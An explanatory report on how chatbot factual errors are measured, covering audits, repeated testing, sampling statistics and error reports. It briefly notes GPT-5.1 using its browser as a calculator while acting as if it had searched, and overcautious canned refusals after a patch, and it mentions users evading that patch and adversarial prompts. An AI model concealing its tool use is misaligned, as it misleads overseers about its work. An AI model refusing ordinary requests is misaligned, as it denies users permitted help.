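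### What the broadcasters found

The journalists scored 2,709 answers to the 30 shared questions, which the broadcasters had collected between May 24 and June 10, 2025. They rated each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- whether the sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether it added opinions that were not in the source
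- whether it gave enough context

For each criterion, an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. The table's last two columns are calculated from the published counts and leave out errors in quotations, which the journalists scored separately.

| Product | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy | Any factual inaccuracy |
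|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 45% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 46% |

The 45% includes true answers that had no links or too little context, so it is not a hallucination rate. The share of answers with a significant factual inaccuracy, 17% across the four products, is closer to a rate of false statements. Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue, mainly in sourcing, but the fewest with a significant factual inaccuracy. In one case it attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a satirical Radio France segment and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

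Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation. When the BBC asked Perplexity about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, its answer included two quotations that it appears to have invented and one that it had altered. Adding quotation errors to the other inaccuracies raises the overall rate from 17% to 20%, with all four products between 18% and 22%.

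The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, in which 45 of its journalists evaluated answers to 100 questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. If the answers are treated as independent, the margin of error on this 14-point fall is about 8 points, so the fall is probably not due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

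The two rounds also differed in ways that make the improvement hard to measure. In 2024, the BBC used business or paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and in 2025 it used the free ones. That change could have hidden some of the improvement. But the 2025 questions included fewer breaking stories, which chatbots tend to get wrong, and that could have made the improvement look larger than it was.

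The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but those results are out of date as a guide to current products. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the test, and OpenAI had replaced that model with a version of GPT-5 by the time the study came out.

### Answers that change from day to day

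The broadcasters' study used one answer per product for each question and broadcaster. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact instead put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that there were five models.

Full Fact's staff scored repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. These ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff compared the answers with reference answers of their own, which the charity published together with the questions. They used five criteria:

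- factuality: whether the claims are accurate
- transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty
- timeliness: whether the information is current
- consistency: whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings
- civic responsibility: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation

The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. There were also a few clear failures of consistency, including a case where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

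As the report's title indicates, a chatbot can answer a question incorrectly on Sunday and correctly on Monday. An auditor who tested it on only one of those days could not tell how often it answers the question correctly.

A chatbot's answer to the same question can change from one day to the next for several reasons. The model picks its words partly at random, the search may return different pages, and the company may have updated the product. The correct answer may also have changed, for example because a new policy took effect. These causes are hard to separate with only one answer a day. If an auditor asks the question five times on each of two days and gets a mix of right and wrong answers on both, randomness is the likely explanation. If all five answers are wrong on the first day and right on the second, the cause is probably something other than randomness.

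An earlier trial by Full Fact (2026), published in August, repeated its questions in a different way. It asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after its own fact checks appeared. Multiple models gave misinformation at both stages. This is a good design because a chatbot with search can find the fact check once it is online, so errors at the second stage show that publishing a correction is not always enough to prevent them.

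Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes the August result as "dozens of major errors," but calculating an error rate requires the number of answers checked. The August trial also seems to have been harder than the October test, since chatbots can find little reliable material about new rumors. This may be why they did worse in August.

### How much information repeats add

An auditor who asks 100 questions five times each gets 500 answers, but they contain less information than answers to 500 different questions, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. The correlation between repeats measures how strong this tendency is. It is 0 if the repeats are independent and 1 if every repeat of a question gives the same result.

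For example, if the correlation is 0.6 and 10% of all answers are wrong, a question that the chatbot has just answered wrongly has a 64% chance of another wrong answer, compared with 4% for a question it has just answered correctly.

The number of independent answers that would be equally informative is:

equivalent answers = questions × repeats / (1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation)

With 100 questions, five repeats and a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 500 / 3.4, or about 147. The table shows the effective sample size for other numbers of repeats, with the margin of error for an error rate of 10%.

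| Times each question is asked | Answers to score | Equivalent independent answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 5.9 points |
| 2 | 200 | 125 | 5.3 points |
| 5 | 500 | 147 | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 156 | 4.7 points |

The equivalent number never exceeds 100 / 0.6, or 167, however often the auditor repeats the 100 questions. Asking 147 different questions once each would be as precise as the five repeats and leave the auditor with 353 fewer answers to score. Adding questions is therefore usually better than adding repeats for estimating an overall rate, unless new questions take a lot of work, for example because an expert has to research each reference answer, and a machine can score the repeats with little effort.

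Repeats are much more useful for studying individual questions. If a chatbot gets a question wrong 20% of the time, a single attempt has a 20% chance of revealing the problem. Five independent attempts have a 67% chance and ten have an 89% chance. (Attempts at one question on one day can be independent even though repeats are correlated across the whole list, because the correlation comes from some questions being harder than others.)

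Full Fact's design is of this second kind. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers per model. If the correlation were again 0.6, these would estimate the overall error rate only about as precisely as 36 independent answers. But they also show, day by day, when each answer changed.

An auditor can estimate the correlation from their own results. They need the overall error rate and the share of pairs of repeats in which both answers are wrong:

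correlation = (share of pairs both wrong − error rate²) / (error rate × (1 − error rate))

If 10% of answers are wrong and both are wrong in 6.4% of pairs, the correlation is (0.064 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.6.

The auditor should report the average error rate over all repeats. The share of questions with at least one wrong answer rises with the number of repeats even if the chatbot stays the same, so using it to compare a product tested five times with one tested once would be unfair.

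### Why audit rates differ from everyday rates

Several tests before the US midterm elections of November 2026 show that audits of the same product can give very different results. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* asked ChatGPT and Google AI routine questions about registration, voting locations, dates and mail voting. In the first round, in late 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained errors. In the second round, in early 2026, neither product's answers contained a verifiable factual error, though many were incomplete.

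In October, Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, found that one in ten of ChatGPT's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, as were one in four of Copilot's and one in three of Claude's. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides that found error rates as high as 48%.

The worse results in October are more likely due to differences between the tests than to ChatGPT getting worse at these questions since early 2026. The October questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, and the project covered 63 closely contested races. A voter guide also contains many facts, so if the 48% counts guides with at least one error, their length would explain part of that figure.

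A single audit can produce several error rates. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all questions, and either a clear error or a misleading claim in 10.9%. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting rules and logistics were outdated or inaccurate. By then, the whole project had collected 151,872 answers from seven products.

McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported the audit for NPR, along with NPR's own test of five chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic objected to some of the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Microsoft and Meta replied only in general terms, and SpaceX did not answer NPR.

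Copilot's one in four is lower than the one in three for its predecessor, Bing Chat, in 2023. But the two tests covered different countries, languages and questions, so the small difference is weak evidence that the product has improved.

Most audits use harder or more topical questions than people usually ask. Everyday use includes many requests to rewrite an email or suggest a recipe, which offer fewer chances for factual error. In the broadcasters' study, results varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The average rate was 44% for the six worst questions and 15% for the six best, so an auditor who used only one of these groups could have reported either figure for the same products.

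Some questions also contain a deliberate mistake. In September 2025, Which?, a British consumer organization, asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. In one question, it deliberately gave the annual allowance for a tax-free savings account as £25,000 instead of £20,000. TechRound reported that ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake. Such questions are reasonable to include because users make similar mistakes. But an audit with many of them will have a higher error rate than everyday use, so auditors should report those results separately.

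Strict scoring also makes chatbots look worse. In the broadcasters' study, 17% of answers had a significant factual inaccuracy, but 48% had at least a minor one, so counting minor inaccuracies almost triples the reported error rate.

Audits also take time to publish, so they often describe versions that people no longer use. Aljamaan and Malki's paper reported results for ChatGPT 3.5 in July 2024, more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. Newer models are usually more accurate, so an old audit is likely to overstate the current hallucination rate.

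Leaked questions can make an audit's error rate too low. Once an auditor publishes questions and answers, later models may be trained on them, or a chatbot with search may find them. A company could also correct those answers without improving the rest. The auditor can keep some questions private and add new ones in each round. If a chatbot gets 5% of the published questions wrong and 12% of equally difficult new ones, leakage is a likely reason. To show later that nobody changed the private questions, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text.

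A fixed list also tends to miss errors that develop during a conversation. The broadcasters asked each question in a new chat, which makes the answers comparable but excludes long conversations, where Bing had trouble in 2023.

### The case for high-stakes questions

Many auditors choose questions about voting, health or legal rights even though these are a small part of what people ask. They argue that the error rate across everyday questions can hide serious failures. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers concerns voting rules and 13.9% of those answers are wrong. Those wrong answers would add only about 0.014 percentage points to the chatbot's overall error rate, so a company that watched only the overall rate would not notice if their number doubled.

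The harm can also be hard to undo. Someone who gets the wrong voter registration deadline may not find out until it is too late to vote, and many people may get the same wrong answer in the same week. The EBU and BBC argue that even when errors are rare, a single false statement about health, security or a conflict can have a large effect. They add that news organizations have procedures for correcting their mistakes, and they want AI companies to be similarly accountable.

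Full Fact also argues for independent testing, saying that the companies "should not be marking their own homework" and that the accuracy of chatbots is now as much a matter of public interest as that of broadcasters or government statistics. Companies publish their own error rates, but they choose the questions and can leave out subjects on which their products do badly.

The main risk is that auditors will pick questions because chatbots fail on them and then present the result as typical. They can avoid this by choosing questions based on the consequences of a wrong answer and fixing the list before they see any answers. They should also report how serious the errors were. In the October election sample, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, including 5.9% that could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step.

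## What shared examples show and what systematic evaluation shows

Most people learn about chatbot errors from posts, complaints and news stories rather than from audits. The number of these reports depends on the error rate, how many people use the chatbot, and what they do when it is wrong.

### How errors become reports

A simple model multiplies four quantities:

reports = answers given × error rate × chance of noticing × chance of sharing

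Suppose users notice 5% of false answers and share 1% of those they notice. If a chatbot gives one million answers and 10% are false, users notice 5,000 of the 100,000 false answers and share 50. If it later gives ten million answers and 2% are false, users notice 10,000 of the 200,000 false answers and share 100. The number of shared examples has doubled, although the error rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was.

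Nobody can calculate the error rate from the reports alone. The same 100 posts from ten million answers would fit an error rate of 20% if users noticed only 0.5% of errors, or 0.2% if they noticed half. The posts prove only that at least 100 of the ten million answers, or 0.001%, were false.

Users are also more likely to notice some kinds of error than others, so posts give a distorted picture of which kinds are common. Suppose that of 10,000 false answers, 1,000 contain an obvious error, such as a miscounted list, and 9,000 contain a subtle one, such as a wrong date. If users notice half of the obvious errors and 2% of the subtle ones, they notice 500 and 180. If they are equally likely to share either kind of error that they notice, obvious errors make up a tenth of the false answers but almost three quarters of the posts.

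### Errors that users miss

Users are most likely to catch an error about something they already know. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, researcher Sam Illingworth (2026) recounts asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude in April 2026 to summarize a paper he had co-written. Claude wrote that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper actually described workshops in which two community groups wrote poems about environmental change, and it did not look at memory. The summary also gave the wrong year.

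Illingworth writes that he caught the invented finding "only because the paper is mine." Janelle Shane could likewise spot Bing's errors about her blog because she writes it. Illingworth's summary was otherwise hard to doubt, since it was well written and a precise figure like 27% makes a sentence look as if someone has checked it. Public examples therefore probably include too many errors about people's own lives and work, and too few about subjects that were new to the user, even though people often use a chatbot because a subject is new to them.

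The errors that remain in newer models may also be harder to notice. Illingworth reports that he almost never gets invented references any more. Instead, the chatbot cites a real source and overstates its findings, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. A user who clicks the link finds a real paper on the right subject and may not read further. Illingworth cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI-written summaries with the original scientific texts, in which most of the ten models made broader generalizations than the originals did.

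He also warns that people stop looking for mistakes when they see fewer of them. Suppose the error rate in the earlier example falls from 2% to 1%, and the share of errors that users notice falls from 5% to 2.5%. The number of posts would drop from 100 to 25, which looks like a fourfold improvement although the error rate only halved. Reports can therefore exaggerate progress as well as hide it.

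Some failures are almost impossible for a user to notice. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, a behavior Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". The calculation could be correct and the answer could look normal, so only someone with access to the record of the model's tool use could tell what had happened.

### The case for sharing examples

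A single confirmed example proves that a failure is possible, which is enough to refute a claim that it never happens or that the company has fixed it. Shortly before Marcus and Davis opened their corpus in January 2023, a Twitter thread falsely claimed that ChatGPT's known problems had been resolved, and many people believed it. Anyone who doubted the thread could check it by trying prompts from the corpus.

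Sharing also reveals kinds of failure that nobody thought to test. Besides their own oversight about counting, Marcus and Davis noted that the public's tests were much more varied than any they could have devised. They considered these tests better in many ways than the published benchmarks.

In February 2023, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that Bing could become repetitive or give unhelpful answers in chats of 15 or more questions. *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* attributes the discovery to "a handful of cases" from the public preview and says internal testing would not typically have found such long chats. A small random sample might have missed them too. According to *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, so a sample of 300 would have contained about three.

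Companies can also search systematically for unfamiliar failures. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behavior. They then audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehavior. If the audit never overlooks a behavior that appears at least ten times, this result makes it unlikely that any new type occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 answers. User posts can't support such a limit, because a lack of posts may only mean that nobody noticed the failure.

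Another reason to share examples is to let outsiders check a company. Marcus and Davis pointed out that OpenAI might be tracking ChatGPT's errors internally, but other scientists had no access to its records or to the training text. Earlier research had found that language models did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that were common in their training text, such as 24, than with rarer ones, such as 23. Outsiders therefore could not tell from a correct answer whether the model could do the calculation or had been trained on a very similar example. Marcus and Davis concluded that outsiders could at best document general tendencies, which requires many examples.

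Public examples can also get results quickly, whereas an audit can take months to publish. After users posted ChatGPT's racist and sexist outputs, OpenAI changed the chatbot almost immediately. A few weeks earlier, Meta had withdrawn the public version of its science model Galactica within 48 hours because of similar posts.

### The case against relying on them

People choose which answers to post, and they rarely post ordinary correct ones. They can also repeat a question until the chatbot gets it wrong. If a chatbot gets a question wrong 5% of the time, someone who asks it 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. A screenshot looks the same whether it took one attempt or 20, so it's important to ask how many the poster made.

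Novelty also affects sharing. The first chatbot to argue with a user about what year it is makes the news, but later cases probably don't. Posts about a failure can therefore become rarer even if the failure stays just as common. A famous example can also increase the number of posts, because many people try the same prompt and post their own versions.

Companies sometimes fix a chatbot's answer to a famous prompt without fixing the underlying problem. After OpenAI's patch, ChatGPT gave a largely canned refusal to prompts like the well-known one asking whether race and gender make someone a good scientist. According to Marcus and Davis, some people got around the patch by asking indirectly, while other prompts now produced absurdly cautious answers. This example concerns bias, but a company could patch a famous factual error in the same way. A tester can check for this by rewording the prompt.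 If the original now works but eight of 20 reworded versions still fail, the fix is too narrow.

Microsoft first responded to the problem with long chats by limiting users to five questions per chat and 50 per day. Posts about strange behavior in long chats would have dwindled even if the model had not changed. Many users asked for longer chats back so that they could search more effectively.

### What drug safety can teach

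Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Doctors, patients and others can voluntarily report suspected side effects after a drug goes on sale. In the United States, the drug regulator, the FDA, collects these reports in a database to help it monitor drug safety.

Adverse event reports can reveal side effects that clinical trials missed. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way* explains that once a drug is in general use, patients may have several illnesses, take other medicines at the same time or use the drug for longer than anyone did in the trials. Similarly, during Bing's preview, members of the public used the chatbot in ways that Microsoft's own testers had not.

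However, the databases include people who had a suspected reaction but not those who took the drug without trouble, so nobody can use them alone to calculate how often a side effect occurs. They also miss most reactions. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that only 5% to 10% are reported, and notes that the share may differ between serious and minor reactions and between drugs.

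The number of reports can also rise without any change in the drugs. Reports to the European Union's database increased after new legislation took effect in 2012, apparently mainly because patients and others outside the health professions reported more minor reactions. A chatbot company that added a prominent "report an error" button would probably see a similar increase. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which examined 20,854 German reports, says that media attention and the newness of a drug may also affect reporting, and concludes that nobody can separate the contributions of these effects.

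Drug safety researchers therefore look for signals, unusual patterns that deserve investigation. Suppose dizziness appears in 5% of the reports about one drug but in only 1% of the reports about all others. That's a good reason to study the drug, though it doesn't show how many patients get dizzy. The same method could work for chatbots. If invented court cases made up 30% of the reports about one chatbot and 10% of those about its competitors, someone should test it on legal questions, even though the difference might only be because more lawyers use it.

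Chatbot reports are easier to verify than drug reports. A patient's dizziness may have a cause other than the drug, but anyone with a full transcript and a reliable source can determine whether the chatbot stated something false. Drug researchers, however, can often estimate the denominator, meaning how widely a drug is used, from prescriptions or sales, as the study of German children did, while only the company knows how many answers its chatbot has given.

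Researchers can also measure how much voluntary reporting misses. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, did this for a glaucoma medicine and a brand of artificial tears. They compared side effects reported voluntarily, per 10,000 standard daily doses sold, with those found by a study that actively monitored patients, per 10,000 doses used.

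A chatbot company could make the same comparison. Suppose it estimates from a random sample that 2% of its ten million answers, or 200,000, are false, and users flag 1,000 of them. Users are then reporting one false answer in 200. The company could repeat the calculation for each type of error. If users flagged one in 20 wrong sums but only one in 2,000 overstated summaries, the company would know that a lack of flags on summaries is very weak evidence that they are accurate.

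### Turning reports into tests

Developers can also reuse users' error reports to test later models. OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error, removes identifying details and has a new model answer the same prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), an AI grader with web access then looks for factual errors. For that model, OpenAI measured claim-level and response-level error rates.

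For GPT-6 Astra and the July version of GPT-5.6, it instead counted responses that contained any error and, separately, responses that repeated the error a user had flagged. These counts can differ because a new model can correct the flagged error and make another. For example, if a user flagged a wrong dissertation title, the new model might give the right title but the wrong year.

The table shows results for six models released in 2026. The results come from OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September), and from its *GPT-5.5 System Card*, *GPT-5.5 Instant* and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (all 2026). Luna is smaller and cheaper than Sol.

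| New model | Compared with | Result on user-flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.4 | 3% fewer responses with an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors; repeated flagged errors significantly less often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 60% lower |
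| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 30% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors; repeated flagged errors significantly less often |

Astra's improvement was largest at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least before answering.

GPT-5.5 improved more on individual claims than its 3% gain suggests. OpenAI reports that its individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct," but that it made more claims per response than GPT-5.4. Taken literally, the 23% means that GPT-5.4 got at least 19% of its claims wrong on these conversations, because increasing a share of correct claims above 81% by 23% would bring it past 100%. OpenAI may have meant that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be false. If so, making about 26% more claims per response would reduce the gain to 3%, since 1.26 × 0.77 = 0.97.

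The May and August results can be combined only if both tests used the same conversations, grader and version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI updated in June. If they did, Sol's error rate would be 75% lower than GPT-5.3 Instant's (0.627 × 0.40 = 0.25), because GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant and Sol's error rate was 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's.

The measured improvement also depends on the choice of prompts. On difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor, a larger improvement than on the flagged conversations. Luna's error rate fell by over 60% on such prompts, twice its improvement on the flagged conversations.

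As OpenAI warns, none of these figures shows how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use.

### How old failures can flatter a new model

A test set made from one model's failures is biased against that model, partly because of chance. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions. It has a 60% chance of being wrong on each of 1,000 hard questions and a 2% chance on each of the other 9,000. It gets about 600 hard questions and 180 easy ones wrong, and a tester collects these 780 failures. If the same chatbot, unchanged, answers those 780 questions again, it will get only about 364 wrong, so its error rate on the set will fall from 100% to 47%.

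The tester can remove this effect by having the old model answer the questions again alongside the new one. But a second bias remains, because two models can have different weaknesses. Suppose the old and new models each consistently fail 500 of the 10,000 questions, with 200 failures in common. They are equally accurate overall, but on the old model's 500 failures, the old model is wrong every time and the new one only 40% of the time. This is because the test leaves out the 300 questions that only the new model fails.

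GPT-5.6 Sol's results in July fit this pattern, since the model improved more on the flagged errors than on errors overall. It may have avoided many old mistakes while making new ones, though other factors, such as longer answers, could also explain the gap.

OpenAI describes the second bias in another section of the Astra card, on prompts designed to trick a model into giving dangerous help. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Astra on these prompts, which OpenAI expected because the prompts had been designed to defeat earlier models. The size of the bias in the hallucination tests is unclear, because OpenAI says only that the flagged conversations came from its "prior models." If they all came from models older than both models being compared, neither would have an obvious disadvantage.

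A company can reduce the bias by adding conversations that the new model's users flag after its release, then testing both models again. The test would still miss errors that users of either model believed and so did not flag. Training on the flagged conversations would make the bias worse, just as leaked questions distort an audit.

### Representative prompts compared with hard ones

Williams and colleagues tested whether hard prompts or representative ones better predict how a model will behave after release. The hard prompts were real ones that had caused OpenAI's models to misbehave. The representative prompts were a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, which the researchers used in the deployment simulation described earlier.

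The comparison of the two methods covered nine categories of disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content and help with violent crime. None of the nine concerns factual errors. Each category was tested across three changes of model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which gave 27 cases. A method was correct in a case if it predicted whether the real rate would rise or fall.

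| Change in the real rate | Representative prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All cases | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Representative prompts had an advantage only for larger changes. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than guessing, but this matters less because a wrong prediction about a small change seldom does much harm.

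Hard prompts can mislead, as one of the larger changes shows. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate at which ChatGPT helped with violent crime fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 answers. But the share of unsafe answers on the hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the simulation correctly predicted a fall.

The gap between 92% and 54% comes from only five of the 13 cases, the ones where the methods gave different results. The representative prompts were right in all five. If the methods were equally good, one or the other would be right in all five about one time in 16. Three of the five cases concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any hard prompt. The hard prompts therefore predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Without the extremism cases, the representative prompts were right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven.

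Hard prompts can also give a poor estimate of the rate itself. For each category, the researchers used three earlier models to work out how hard-prompt scores related to real rates, then estimated GPT-5.4's rate from its score. The simulation was more accurate than these estimates in six of the nine categories. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the hard prompts about nonviolent crime, which led to an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0. Because the researchers corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the real rates, they don't treat this comparison as confirmation of their hypothesis.

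It is unclear whether the results apply to hallucinations. OpenAI selected both the user-flagged conversations and the hard prompts because earlier models had failed on them, so the flagged conversations could mislead in the same way. But factual errors are far more common than disallowed content, so a test set with no failures, as happened with extremism, is less likely. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing its results on flagged conversations with the error rates in random samples of ChatGPT traffic before and after each release.

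### Using reports to find failures and samples to measure them

Reports and random samples work best together. Suppose 12 users complain that a chatbot overstates the findings of research papers. The company that runs it could proceed as follows:

1. **Confirm the failure.** Staff compare each summary with the paper, then repeat and reword the requests in new chats to learn when the failure occurs.
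2. **Define it.** They write a grading rule, such as "the summary states a cause where the paper reports only a correlation." They do this before looking at any sample, so that the results can't influence the rule.
3. **Measure it.** They draw a random sample of 500 research summaries from the past month, including those nobody complained about. If 60 break the rule, the rate is 12% of research summaries, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. If such summaries make up 2% of all answers, the failure affects 0.24% of all answers.
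4. **Fix it and measure again.** After changing the chatbot, they grade a new random sample with the same rule. If 30 of 500 summaries now break it, the rate has fallen to 6%. The margin of error on the six-point fall is about 3.5 points, so it is probably real.
5. **Keep the reports as a separate test.** They rerun the original 12 requests on every new version to check that the old failures have not returned, but leave them out of the rate.

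The company should also regularly check a random sample of the chatbot's answers, since users can't report errors they don't notice. For difficult subjects, it can ask specialists to question the chatbot about their own work, as Illingworth did by accident.

An outsider can follow the same steps using a fixed list of questions instead of the company's logs. For example, an auditor could choose 100 papers at random from several journals, ask the chatbot to summarize each one, and have the papers' authors check the summaries. The resulting rate would apply to those journals and that wording of the request, not to everything users ask.
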